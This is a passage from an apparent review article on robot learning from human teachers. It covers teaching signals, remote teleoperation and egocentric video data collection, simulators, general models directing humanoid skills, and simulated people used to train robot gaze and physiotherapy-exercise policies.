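People showed the wiping movement again when the robot left it out. They also gave more demonstrations when the robot took a shortcut with the phone, even though the phone ended up in the right place. The paper is inconsistent about whether this second difference is statistically significant, but people generally seemed to treat a faithful copy as the correct response. In their second demonstration, people emphasised the important parts of the action if the robot's first attempt was partly right, and simplified the action if it was wrong.

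The robot's gaze affected people during their demonstrations. For one group, the robot watched the object or looked ahead to where it would end up. For another, it stared at a fixed point. People moved the object more slowly with the attentive robot and took 9.0 seconds per demonstration, compared with 6.7 seconds with the staring one. For a third group, the robot's gaze shifted at random between the object, its start and end positions, and the person's face and hand. These demonstrations lasted 8.9 seconds. The results for random and attentive gaze did not differ significantly, so people slowed down for a robot that seemed to be looking, whether or not it was following what they did.

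The robot did not learn and always responded to a given action the same way, so the experiment cannot show whether the new demonstrations would produce a better policy.

Vollmer and colleagues suggest that a robot could take a shortcut on purpose to find out what matters. After the robot copied an action faithfully, people gave about the same number of demonstrations whether or not the movement mattered, so the robot could learn little from their response. After a shortcut, they gave noticeably more when the movement mattered. But a teacher who mistakes the shortcut for a real failure may simplify the next demonstration and leave out something useful.

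### Showing the teacher what is unclear

Thomaz and Breazeal's best-known learner, Sophie, was a video-game character rather than a physical robot. It had to bake a cake, and people taught it by moving a slider to send rewards between −1 and 1. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, 17 of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task, but their strategies greatly affected how long it took.

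Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward as a judgement of what the learner has just done, but the participants also used rewards to encourage what they hoped Sophie would do next. If Sophie turned towards a bowl and someone sent a reward to encourage it to pick the bowl up, the algorithm would credit the turn instead. The participants also changed how they gave rewards as they formed a clearer idea of how Sophie worked.

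Thomaz and Breazeal later gave people a separate way to guide Sophie, and used its gaze to show when it needed guidance. According to Vollmer and colleagues, Sophie looked at the objects involved in each action it was considering, so it looked for longer when it had more options. During this pause, people could mark an object on the screen to recommend it. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing the research, reports that when people could see Sophie's gaze, they gave more guidance when it was uncertain and less when it was certain. Unlike the random gaze in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, Sophie's gaze reflected the options the algorithm was considering.

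A physical robot can send a similar signal. In Thomaz and Cakmak's *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, 14 people taught Junior, a humanoid torso about 10 inches high, what it could do with five objects. People placed an object in front of Junior, which poked or grasped it and recorded what happened. For half the participants, Junior raised its head towards the person and lowered it again when it could not centre the object in its camera view, for example because the object was too close. Nobody had explained the movement, but these participants responded appropriately, and their responses reduced the effect of errors.

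Watching Junior also helped people choose examples. They usually stayed with one object until something interesting happened. Thomaz and Cakmak compared these examples with a systematic set of 756 trials, in which they moved each object in quarter-inch steps. Rare outcomes, such as the lid coming off a box, were about twice as common in people's examples as in the systematic set. One person discovered that Junior would drop a ball into the open box. Thomaz and Cakmak estimated that a systematic search of such combinations would take roughly 67,000 trials, and that about five of them would produce this result.

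People missed things too. For instance, 29% never noticed that a poke could tip an object over, so they gave Junior no examples of it.

### When the robot only seems to learn

A teacher may believe that a robot is learning when it isn't. Dallas and colleagues therefore place each study on their scale twice, once for how often the robot updates what it has learned and once for how often the teacher would think it does. They judge the second from visible changes in the robot's behaviour. Their model classifies studies without equations, and they did not run an experiment, so they can suggest that a mismatch between the two harms teaching but cannot measure by how much.

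Vollmer and colleagues' robot looked as if it was learning continuously because of its gaze. Dallas and colleagues consider the extra effort that such a robot prompts from its teachers wasted.

When a robot learns only after the session, the teacher cannot see what it still needs to learn. In the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, people in this position tended to give repetitive or overly cautious demonstrations. One remedy is for the robot to request particular demonstrations as it learns. In a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, a learner that did this learned faster than one that received all its demonstrations beforehand, and its teachers found the work less mentally demanding.

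In an earlier study by the same group, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. It still learned only once, at the end, but its teachers placed more importance on varied data than people who taught a stationary robot. According to Dallas and colleagues, the data were also more diverse and the robot performed better. This is evidence that a robot's behaviour can change what teachers believe, leading them to give more varied demonstrations that produce a better policy. However, moving the robot changes its starting position whatever the teacher believes, so the teachers' beliefs may explain only part of the improvement.

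Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, tested a robot that really did learn as people taught it. In a primary school, 58 children aged 8 and 9 took part in a study in which they taught a small humanoid robot French vocabulary or grammar. The robot began by guessing. After each answer, the child tapped "correct" or "incorrect" on a tablet, the robot's eyes turned green or red, and its software updated the value of that answer:

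new value = old value + α × (feedback − old value)

The feedback is +1 or −1, and α sets how much each tap changes an answer's value. If α is 0.5 and a right answer starts at 0, two taps of "correct" raise its value to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If the child then taps "incorrect" by mistake, the value falls to −0.125, so the robot ranks the right answer below one it has never tried.

Seeing how the robot responds cannot make up for a teacher's uncertainty about the subject. The children's feedback was accurate 89% of the time for vocabulary and 74% for grammar. Each session had 15 rounds, so a robot learning grammar would typically receive about four wrong signals. It had six French articles to classify and saw each only two or three times, so correct feedback had little chance to outweigh a mistake.

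In the vocabulary game, the children's median time per round fell from 12.6 to 9.3 seconds. The study doesn't show whether the robot's body helped them teach, because the comparison group practised French alone on a tablet instead of teaching a character on a screen.

### How the robot asks for feedback

The form of a question can affect how useful the answer is. In Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues' *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2023), people taught a real robot to play cup-and-ball by swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup. Some gave each attempt a star rating, while others watched two attempts and chose the better one.

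The robot learned faster from the comparisons. The two versions used different optimisation algorithms, which could have explained the difference, but a follow-up study traced it to how well people gave each kind of feedback. One likely reason is that people have to apply the same standard throughout when they give star ratings. Someone might give an early near miss four stars, but a similar attempt only two after seeing better ones. People don't need to remember what four stars meant when they compare attempts.

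People rated the experience of using the two systems about the same, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which one helped the robot learn.

### When the teacher sees more than the robot

A teacher can know too much about the task, as well as too little about the robot. In *Human and robot perception in large-scale learning from demonstration* (Crick and colleagues, 2011), people used a web-based interface to teach a robot to get through a maze. Some saw an ordinary, detailed video feed, while others saw only what the robot could perceive.

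The people with the restricted view were worse at driving the robot through the maze, but robots trained on their demonstrations learned faster, performed more accurately and generalised better than robots trained by people with the full video.

The reason is that a demonstration may depend on something that the robot's recording leaves out. If *o* is what the robot senses and *x* is what only the teacher can see, the teacher chooses an action that depends on both:

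a = f(o, x)

The policy receives only *o*. If training minimises the squared error, the best the policy can do is to output the average of the teacher's actions for that reading:

π(o) = average of a, given o

Suppose a robot at a junction senses only an opening on each side, while the teacher can see on the video which way leads out. Half the demonstrations turn 90 degrees left and half turn 90 degrees right, but the robot's readings are identical. Averaging the turns gives 0 degrees, which sends the robot straight into the wall. A diffusion policy can keep the two options separate, but it would still turn the wrong way about half the time. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would also lack the information behind the teacher's choice.

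A teacher who sees only the robot's sensor readings cannot guide it using information it lacks. They have to find a rule that works with those readings, such as always following the right-hand wall. The resulting route may be slower, but the robot can reproduce it.

The experiment shows that a richer view can make someone a worse teacher. It does not show that remote teaching is better than teaching in person, because both groups taught over the web. But a person standing next to a robot usually has the richest view. They can see around the robot's arm and remember what is behind a cupboard door. When they guide it by hand, they can also feel resistance that the robot may have no sensor to record, as with the sanitizer pump.

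The mismatch has probably narrowed since 2011 for robots whose policies use several cameras, but better cameras will not give a robot everything a person knows. The mismatch also matters less when the teacher chooses examples rather than actions. Junior's teachers gave it more practice with a light, rough ball than with a heavy, smooth one, although Junior could not sense weight or texture. Junior tried each action itself and recorded the result, so the teachers' choices did not give it false instructions.

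### Which signals need a body

A person in the room could avoid the problem in the maze by looking at a screen that shows only the robot's sensor readings, and the screen would work equally well in another building. A screen could also show which actions a robot is considering and whether it has updated its policy, since Sophie's teachers could respond to its uncertainty without a physical robot.

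A display can improve on a physical signal. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, built a robot that turns its head and on-screen eyes towards whatever it is attending to. In one version, each eye also showed a small picture of that object or place. The researchers asked 33 people to give the robot simple tasks, such as putting a can on a plate, and to stop it if it made a mistake. With the pictures, people felt they could better understand and predict what the robot was doing. When it went for the wrong object, they stopped it after 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 5.5 seconds without the pictures.

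This tested supervision rather than teaching, because the robot was not learning. But the robot's head turned in both versions, so the improvement came from the pictures, which a remote teacher could also see on a screen.

Physical gestures such as Junior's upward look depend more on sharing a room, because they are designed for a person sitting in front of the robot. On a video feed, a teacher may not be able to tell which of two mugs a robot is facing. Software could instead outline the mug in the video.

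The robot's attempt at a physical task is the part of the loop that most clearly needs a body. If a robot presses a pump too gently, the teacher can see the mistake, either in person or by video. A simulated robot might not show the same mistake unless the simulator models the pump accurately. For the other signals, having a body matters less than whether they come from the learning system itself, since people slowed down even for a robot that was looking around at random.

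## Teaching at a distance

A screen can show many of the signals a teacher needs, so the teacher can be in another building or country. Robot companies now collect demonstrations remotely on a scale that would be hard to reach in person. They also use general AI models that already contain a good deal of information about households.

| Route | What it supplies | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
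| Remote operation | The robot's own camera images and commands | The feel of contact, and some accuracy when the network is slow |
| Egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint | People doing tasks in real homes and workplaces | Forces, robot commands and the robot's own mistakes |
| Demonstrations in a simulator | Motion and calculated contact forces | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
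| General pretrained models | Broad knowledge of objects and tasks | Practice in moving a particular body |

### What a slow connection does to a demonstration

An operator who feels contact late will push too far. Suppose a signal takes 0.2 seconds to travel from the robot to the operator and back, and the operator is lowering the gripper towards a table at 10 cm per second. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the stop command arrives 0.2 seconds after the gripper touches the table, when its target position is already 2 cm below the surface. A spring-like controller with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre then presses the gripper down with 6 newtons, and nothing in the recording shows that the operator only meant to touch the table.

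MIRMI's *Training Robots Remotely*, from the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, names delay and lost data as the main difficulties of remote teaching, especially for tasks that depend on precise force feedback. The institute's system detects which parts of a demonstration the network has degraded and reduces their influence on what the robot learns. The simplest way to do this is to add a weight *w_t*, between 0 and 1, to the imitation-learning error:

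Σ_t w_t × loss(π(o_t), a_t)

Suppose four demonstrations pass through the same state. In three of them the command is 10 mm, and in the fourth, which was affected by a delay, it is 30 mm. If the loss is the squared error and all four count equally, the policy learns to move 15 mm. If the delayed demonstration has a weight of 0.1 and the others keep a weight of 1, the policy learns to move 10.6 mm.

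Giving less weight to damaged moments cannot recover the information lost over the network. Delay does the most damage while the robot is touching something, so this weighting may leave the robot with few good examples of how hard to press.

### People who operate robots for a living

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He works for Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells movement data to robot makers for up to $1,000 an hour, according to a Los Angeles Times report from May 2026. After each attempt he checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again.

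Flores is close enough to pick up the mug, although the newspaper describes this as remote control. China has more than 40 state-owned data-collection centres, which also employ people on site. Other companies use operators who are far away. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots in Massachusetts, and people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston control their arms. Gatsby, a cleaning service, used an operator in Mexico to clean a home in San Francisco with a humanoid robot.

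When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the attempt. This keeps bad commands out of the training data, but it can remove useful examples of recovering from a mistake. He also moves the mug and changes the objects around it, which adds variety without adding bad commands.

### A remote operator in the home

The California company 1X has already started selling its humanoid robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and plans to finish training it through remote operation. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only very basic things alone, such as opening a door, and probably can't handle tasks longer than 30 seconds. For anything harder, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates the robot, seeing and hearing the home through it. Each session also provides training data.

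SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of NEO's movements. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Since a human was making the decisions, much of the difficulty lies in the robot's body and its controls.

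The privacy terms limit when the operator can connect and what they can see:

- The owner has to schedule each session and then let the operator in, by voice or by phone.
- Lights around the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected.
- 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.
- Owners can opt out of sharing data to improve NEO. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company says that it does not sell the data or use it to build profiles.

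These protections are incomplete. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. He also describes data sharing as part of a social contract with the first buyers, because the company cannot improve the robot without it.

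Blurring also makes teaching harder because it can hide facial reactions that a person in the room would notice. If someone winces as NEO picks up their favourite mug, the operator may not see it but can still hear a complaint.

It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO at home yet. In May 2026 the company had 10,000 preorders and expected to ship the first robots later that year. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), published on 25 October in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset. According to SMARTmania, the factory is already building robots and customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027, but its article refers to the first owners in the future tense.

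### Filming people instead of operating robots

Remote operation requires a robot for every minute of data collected. In *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it as expensive and hard to scale. They instead trained a policy on a mixture of human and humanoid demonstrations. A person can record demonstrations with a head-mounted camera, without a robot.

*How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, a CNN report by Yang from April 2026, describes Micro1, a California company with about 4,000 people in 71 countries who film themselves cooking, cleaning, gardening and looking after pets. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 40 hours each. Hourly wages in the industry range from $5 to $20, depending on the region.

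The founder of another company, Objectways, told CNN that his firm can use only about half of the footage its contractors submit. At that rate, the wage cost would double to between $10 and $40 per usable hour. This is still far below Encord's $1,000, but the comparison overstates video's cost advantage because Encord's figure is a selling price that also has to cover robots, premises and profit.

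The variety of people's homes is harder to capture without filming in them. Brooms and kitchens in India differ from those in the United States, and some American customers pay extra for footage from American homes. A laboratory could replicate one kitchen, as Encord has done, but not thousands.

### From a human hand to a robot's joints

A video contains no robot commands, so software has to work them out. *λ0* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a humanoid model of the same name, developed at Alibaba. People wore a camera at the height of the robot's own camera, a headset, and trackers that recorded 24 points on the body. Software estimated the positions of 21 joints in each hand from the video.

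The person and the robot look different, so the software erases the person's forearms from each frame, fills in the background and draws the robot's arms in their place. The replay in hand guiding serves the same purpose.

The motion needs more work. Suppose a person's arm is 60 cm long and the robot's is 45 cm. If the robot copies the person's joint angles while reaching straight out for a mug, its hand will stop 15 cm short. The robot needs different joint angles that put its hand in the same place. Finding them is called inverse kinematics, and in its simplest form the software looks for the joint angles *q* that minimise

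‖f(q) − x‖²

where *x* is the position of the person's hand and *f(q)* is where the robot's hand ends up with those angles.

Even correct joint angles leave an error in hand position, because a walking, balancing robot does not follow its commands exactly. The software therefore runs the motion through the robot's controller, measures how far the hands miss their targets, adjusts the commands and repeats. In a check on 50 tasks, correcting the joint angles and then the commands reduced the average position error from 17.0 cm to 3.8 cm. An error of 3.8 cm is still enough to knock over a mug, which is one reason the model also trains on robot demonstrations.

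### How much human video helps

λ0 learns in three stages. It first learns hand movements from existing egocentric datasets, then whole-body movement from 500 hours of the new recordings, and finally the target tasks from teleoperated demonstrations on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.30 m tall. Xu, Chen and colleagues left out one or both of the human stages and tested each version on four physical tasks, such as moving a box and putting toys away, with ten trials per task. The robot demonstrations were the same in every version. "Progress" gives credit for partly completed tasks.

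| Human data used | Full success | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 54.0% |
| Hand movements only | 22.5% | 59.9% |
| Whole-body movements only | 50.0% | 75.9% |
| Both | 62.5% | 80.4% |

Using both kinds of data led to 25 successes, compared with 6 using neither, a difference too large to be chance. The last improvement, from 50.0% to 62.5%, is much less certain because it amounts to only five trials out of 40.

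Progress rose with more recordings, from 59.9% with no whole-body data to 64.2% with 5% of it, 72.1% with a quarter and 76.4% with half. The remaining half, another 250 hours, added four percentage points, about as much as the first 25 hours. Because each further gain needs much more data, the cheapest source has an advantage. Micro1's contractors film 320 times as many hours each month as this dataset contains, though without the body trackers.

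In the same report, a human demonstration of closing a laptop or pulling a curtain took 33 person-seconds of labour, including setting up and resetting. A teleoperated robot demonstration took 141, partly because teleoperation needed two people. Policies trained on 200 human demonstrations scored 53.3% on average, and policies trained on 50 robot demonstrations scored 60.0%.

Multiplying these out gives about 111 minutes of labour for the human demonstrations and 117 for the robot ones, so the robot demonstrations did at least as well for roughly the same labour. Each human demonstration is quicker to record but teaches the robot less. For these tasks, the main advantage of human demonstrations is that people can record them without a robot, so many people can do it at once and in their own homes.

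Human video also helps with unfamiliar objects. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining*, an earlier paper on the same model, using objects that appeared in human demonstrations but never in robot ones. Average progress was 55.8%, compared with 48.4% for a version trained on robot data alone. They tested only the G1, and they acknowledge that human and robot motion still don't match perfectly because of differences in body proportions and viewpoint.

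Company results point the same way, although outside researchers have not reviewed them. According to Yang, Nvidia reported in February 2026 that adding more than 20,000 hours of egocentric video improved success by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and using a syringe. Figure, another humanoid maker, tested its Helix 2.5 model on making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms in 30 homes new to the model. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised whole-task success from 9% to 56%.

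Some systems need no teleoperated demonstrations. In *HoMMI*, Xu, Park and colleagues taught a two-armed mobile robot from human demonstrations alone, recording manipulation with a handheld device and adding cameras worn by the demonstrator. Xu, Chen and colleagues also tried human demonstrations alone, and average progress across seven tasks was 62.2%.

All these rates are low for a product. Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics told CNN that humanoids in factories complete their tasks 99.9% of the time, and that even the usual 70 to 80% success rate for folding T-shirts is too low for his industrial partners.

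### Demonstrating in a simulator

Video doesn't record force, and teleoperation often distorts it. *Is a Simulation better than Teleoperation for Acquiring Human Manipulation Skill Data?* (2024), from the South Korean university KAIST, tested whether people could better demonstrate tasks that depend on force by using virtual objects. The tasks were cutting a flat surface, fitting a peg into a tight hole and pushing a plug into a flexible pipe.

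When someone teleoperates a physical robot, they have to wait for a heavy machine to respond, and the device may make a hard surface feel soft. A simulator has no heavy machine to move, so it can calculate the contact force and pass it to the person's hand with very little delay, and it can make a rigid object feel rigid. The researchers found that using the simulator came close to working with bare hands and effectively captured how people used force.

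The KAIST result concerns the quality of the demonstrations, and a policy trained on them will still fail if the simulated pipe bends differently from a real one. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Yang's report that training in simulation is generally less effective for handling physical objects, such as picking up a glass. People can demonstrate how they use force well in a simulator even if its objects don't behave like real ones.

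### A general model that directs existing skills

A robot may also be able to work in a new home without any demonstrations there. Many humanoids have three layers of software. A vision-language model interprets images and instructions, a vision-language-action model turns the resulting plan into movement commands, and a controller keeps the robot balanced while it carries them out. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the middle layer is still necessary. Their system, built at Stanford and Caltech, directs a G1's existing skills with GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

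The robot first explores the home, with Astra choosing where it goes and looks while cameras and a laser scanner record the room. Astra then uses the recordings to build a three-dimensional copy of the room in a simulator. This copy serves as a memory of where things are when the robot cannot see them.

When someone gives an instruction, Astra picks one of five skills (walking to a place, picking up, putting down, opening a drawer, or taking something out of one) and a target. The robot carries out the skill and reports what happened. If a grasp fails, the robot tries again, and if it keeps failing, Astra changes the plan.

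Huh and colleagues showed two tasks in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. In one, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The robot found the right drawer from its stored images, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

Two filmed successes are too few to establish a success rate. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* lists weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge. The robot stands still while Astra works out the next step, its finger motors overheat with long use, and building the copy of the room takes time and money. Most of the videos run faster than real time, and parts of the drawer sequence, which includes failed attempts, run at 14 times normal speed.

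Tests by the non-profit Robocurve, reported by Berliner Zeitung, give a better idea of how reliable this approach is. Astra controlled two robot arms and put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but it succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at a harder task.

Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a larger test from November 2026, in which nine general models wrote code to direct a simulated G1. Each could practise a task five times before the scored trials. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks and scored 71.0 with partial credit. The version of Astra used in HomeBody scored 46.1. All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. In a separate experiment, seven of them broke a dish after being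 told it was fragile.

Grasping was the persistent problem. Nobody has to demonstrate that spoiled milk goes in the bin, because a model can draw on general knowledge about homes, but that knowledge does not cover how a robot's fingers should close on a wet plate. HomeBody avoids part of this difficulty by using skills that already work, but it can do only what those skills allow.

Better control software may help as much as a better model. When Robocurve let Astra change movement speeds and send several commands at once, it stood three bottles upright in 10 out of 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt.

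### Quantity without anyone responding

Teaching at a distance also widens the choice of teacher. A surgeon or a skilled machinist can teach robots in several places without travelling, and professional operators get far more practice than a robot's owner would. Judging by the numbers, the better approach for skills such as carrying a box or folding a towel is to collect data at a distance and add a smaller number of robot demonstrations.

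This data contains much less about how to behave around people. Micro1's vice president of robotics data, Arian Sadeghi, told CNN that the company needs "probably billions of hours" and has not yet started on human interactions. Filming a family dinner would help only partly, because the family would be reacting to a relative rather than to a 30 kg machine reaching across the table. The founder of Objectways says his company has started testing robots around dogs, but that testing them around babies is still a long way off.

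One exception is *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), a dataset of 260 tasks performed by a teleoperated humanoid, some of them with a person. It records how people act towards a robot, but a human operator chooses the robot's responses. People may react differently to an autonomous robot that hesitates or misunderstands.

A robot can also learn one person's preferences from video. *MEMORA* (2026) describes a system that builds a memory from a person's first-person video, including which of several similar objects they chose and the order they used them in. A G1 robot then followed a plan based on that memory in two table-top tasks. The video can show that someone always takes the blue mug, but not whether they would mind the robot reaching past them to get it.

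Of the remote methods, live remote operation is the closest to face-to-face teaching. Encord plans a centre where operators will watch working robots and take control when something goes wrong. They will see the robot's own mistakes, which nobody can film in advance, and each intervention could become a demonstration of how to recover. The robot would also need to record the reaction of the person in the room to learn whether the mistake bothered them.

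## Learning social behaviour from simulations and recordings

Videos of people doing chores rarely show how anyone responds to a robot. A robot that works around people has to learn where to look, when to speak and how much effort to ask of a patient who is getting tired. Researchers have tried to teach or test this behaviour with recordings, simulated people and professionals acting as patients. These methods save time and avoid having a robot learn by trial and error on a child or a patient.

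### How a stand-in differs from a person

What a person does next depends partly on what the robot has just done. If *x_t* describes the person at moment *t* (for example, their position and tiredness) and *a_t* is the robot's action, then

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)

A recorded person does the same thing whatever the robot does. A simulated person can react, but only according to a version of *f* that someone wrote or fitted to data, and that version will be wrong in places.

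Training tends to find those places, because the algorithm keeps whichever action scores best in the simulator. Suppose a robot can talk to someone from 2 metres, 1 metre or 30 cm away, and that people would rate their comfort at 5, 6 and 2. The simulator gets the first two right but gives 30 cm an 8, because nobody programmed the simulated person to step back. The policy will choose 30 cm, and more training in the same simulator won't correct this choice.

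### Predicting where a viewer will look

In *Hri-Free*, Abawi and Fu (2025) used recordings to test a robot's gaze without recruiting participants. Their model predicts where a particular viewer of a video will look next. It uses the picture, the sound, the expressions and gaze of the people on screen, and the points where the viewer has just looked. It maps where the viewer is likely to look, and the robot looks at the most likely point. Abawi's doctoral thesis, *Multimodal Social Cue Integration for Attention Modeling and Robot Gaze Control* (2024), describes the procedure in detail.

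The model had already learned from eye-tracking recordings of people watching videos of social scenes. The test used iCub, a humanoid robot with cameras in its movable eyes:

1. A monitor plays one second of video and pauses, while iCub records it with its own camera and microphones.
2. The model predicts the map for one viewer, and iCub looks at the highest point.
3. A simulated iCub makes the same movement in front of a simulated monitor, which shows where the viewer really looked.
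4. Software compares the predicted map with the real one.

Abawi repeated this for 39 viewers of 19 videos from one dataset and 33 viewers of 60 videos from another, which took about 55 hours of robot time. One of the two scores, normalised scanpath saliency, is

score = (value where the viewer looked − average of the map) / standard deviation of the map

If the map's values average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value where the viewer looked is 0.4, the score is 2. Guessing would score 0 on average. The other score measures how well the map ranks the places people looked at above the rest.

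The model scored lower with iCub's recordings than with the original video files. Abawi also checked whether the viewers who were easy to predict from the files were easy to predict from iCub's recordings. On the first score, the correlation was 0.76 for the larger dataset and 0.50 for the smaller one. On the second, it was 0.48 and 0.17. Abawi and Fu describe the correlations as strong, but only the 0.76 fits that description. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy, because the correlation would be 1 if every viewer's score fell by the same amount.

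The test was also easier than a live conversation. At each step, the model received the points where the viewer had actually looked, so its errors could not build up. A robot talking to someone has no such viewer and would have to rely on its own earlier predictions. When Abawi tried this with the video files, the scores fell. The pauses also gave iCub extra time. The smaller dataset amounts to about four hours of viewing, but the test took 13 hours, so a live person would have had to pause for about two seconds after each second of conversation. The graphics cards were old, so newer ones could shorten this delay.

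The people in the videos could not react to iCub. In another experiment in the thesis, people working together finished a task faster if iCub had looked happy at the start, an effect that a recording cannot show.

The model had learned about gaze from recordings of people, and the robot learned nothing during the test, yet the University of Surrey's press release, *Robots learning without us?* (2025), opens by claiming that humans no longer have exclusive control over training social robots. The experiment supports the release's narrower claim that the method reduces the need for large studies with people in the early stages. Abawi writes that researchers will still need studies with people to judge whether a robot's behaviour seems natural.

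### Training gaze on simulated people

*ARI humanoid robot imitates human gaze behaviour using reinforcement learning* (Ghamati, Zaraki and Amirabdollahian, 2024) describes a gaze policy trained in simulation and then tried with people. The researchers varied the simulation at random so that the policy would not depend on its details, then ran the policy without further training on ARI, a humanoid 165 cm tall. They report that ARI identified and responded to the important points in its surroundings.

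A later paper from the same group gives figures for a newer version. Ghamati, Banitalebi Dehkordi and colleagues, in *Learning to Gaze*, had the policy choose between eight targets: up to six people, an object or the surroundings. The reward for looking at a person was

reward = value of what the person is doing + value of their distance

The first value came from earlier research in which 11 people watched a seven-minute video of a conversation while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Speaking or entering the room is worth 100, a hand gesture 65, leaving 55 and a facial expression 45. The researchers set the distance values at 1,000 for someone in the robot's personal space, 100 for someone at a social distance and 10 for someone farther away. Someone who smiles beside the robot is therefore worth 1,045, and someone who speaks from a social distance only 200. When people are at different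 distances, the distance values nearly always outweigh the eye-tracking values in deciding where the robot looks.

In simulation, the best version of the policy always found the right target, while a controller with hand-written rules found it 94.2% of the time. On the physical robot, the policy was right in 95.1% of 448 trials. However, only three people took part, all experimenters, averaging about 150 trials each, so the reported margin of error (92.7% to 96.7%) does not measure how well the policy would work with new people.

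Results for looking at people were also weaker than the overall figure. The F1 score, which penalises missed and wrong choices and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.63 and 0.78 for these targets. Many of the correct trials probably involved easier targets, such as the surroundings.

These trials are evidence that a gaze policy can transfer from a simulator to a physical robot. They don't show that people are comfortable with the result, because the reward doesn't depend on people's reactions. The robot gets its 1,000 points even if the person beside it dislikes being stared at. Randomly varying the simulation would not fix this unless some variations included people who object. Researchers could add some reactions using data from virtual robots, since *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* found that people's attention follows a robot's gaze whether the robot is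 virtual or in the room.

### Practitioners who act as patients

An exercise robot has to account for how its instructions affect the person, because too many repetitions can cause an injury. In *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) thought it too risky to collect data from patients before they had a well-tested policy. Instead, they asked 33 practitioners, mostly physiotherapists and occupational therapists, to act as patients with arm injuries. The practitioners had almost ten years' experience on average.

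A researcher secretly controlled an ARI robot while it led the exercises. Motion sensors counted repetitions, and the robot asked how hard each exercise had felt. The 63 sessions lasted 16 hours in total and included 5,187 repetitions. Bettosi and colleagues used data from these sessions to define three types of patient, based on how well they tolerated exertion, and six patterns for a day's performance, such as a gradual decline.

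The simulated patient follows a simple rule. If they can do 8 repetitions and the robot asks for 7, they do 7. If it asks for 9 or 12, they do 8. They report an exertion of 3 out of 10 when the robot asks for exactly what they can do, less when it asks for too little and more when it asks for too much. After each set, the robot receives

reward = 0.8 × (repetitions done / repetitions possible)² + 0.2 × (1 − (exertion − 3)² / c)

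where *c* is 2 or 3, depending on the exertion. (The researchers then rescale the result.)

Suppose a patient with a high tolerance can do 8 repetitions. If the robot asks for 9, the patient does 8. In the sessions, practitioners of this type reported an average exertion of 4.4 when the robot asked too much, which would give a reward of 0.87. If the robot asks for 7 and the patient reports 1.3, the average for being asked too little, the reward would be 0.52. The robot therefore loses less reward by asking this patient for one repetition too many than for one too few. Patients with a low tolerance report more exertion when the robot asks too much, so it loses more reward with them.

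The trained policy reflects this. The table shows its results on simulated days when the patient was struggling.

| Patient's tolerance | Repetitions asked for beyond what the patient could do, per set | Average exertion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.27 | 3.71 |
| Average | 0.92 | 4.66 |
| High | 1.10 | 4.38 |

The policy did adapt to the patient. Its initial demands were too high because it had no data on the patient's performance that day, but it had reduced them by the third of 18 sets.

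But simulated patients who do too much in one set can do just as much in the next. They never get hurt or give up, although the practitioners could end a session if they thought a patient could not continue. A policy that asks for one repetition too many in every set might therefore work well in the simulator but badly in a clinic.

The robot asked for six repetitions per set, or four in the sessions meant to be too easy, so the sessions could not show how patients respond to different demands. The researchers instead assumed that exertion rises linearly, reaching 10 when the robot asks for five repetitions too many. The practitioners also knew whether they were supposed to be overexerted, so their behaviour shows how professionals expect patients to behave rather than how patients actually behave.

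Reported exertion affects the reward during training, but the policy's only inputs are the set number, the patient's type and the repetitions done in the last two sets. A patient who finishes a set and says that it hurt would therefore get the same next instruction as one who finishes it and found it easy.

Bettosi and colleagues tested the policy only on patients simulated with the same model they used to train it. They plan to test it with real patients next.

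### Learning during live sessions with children

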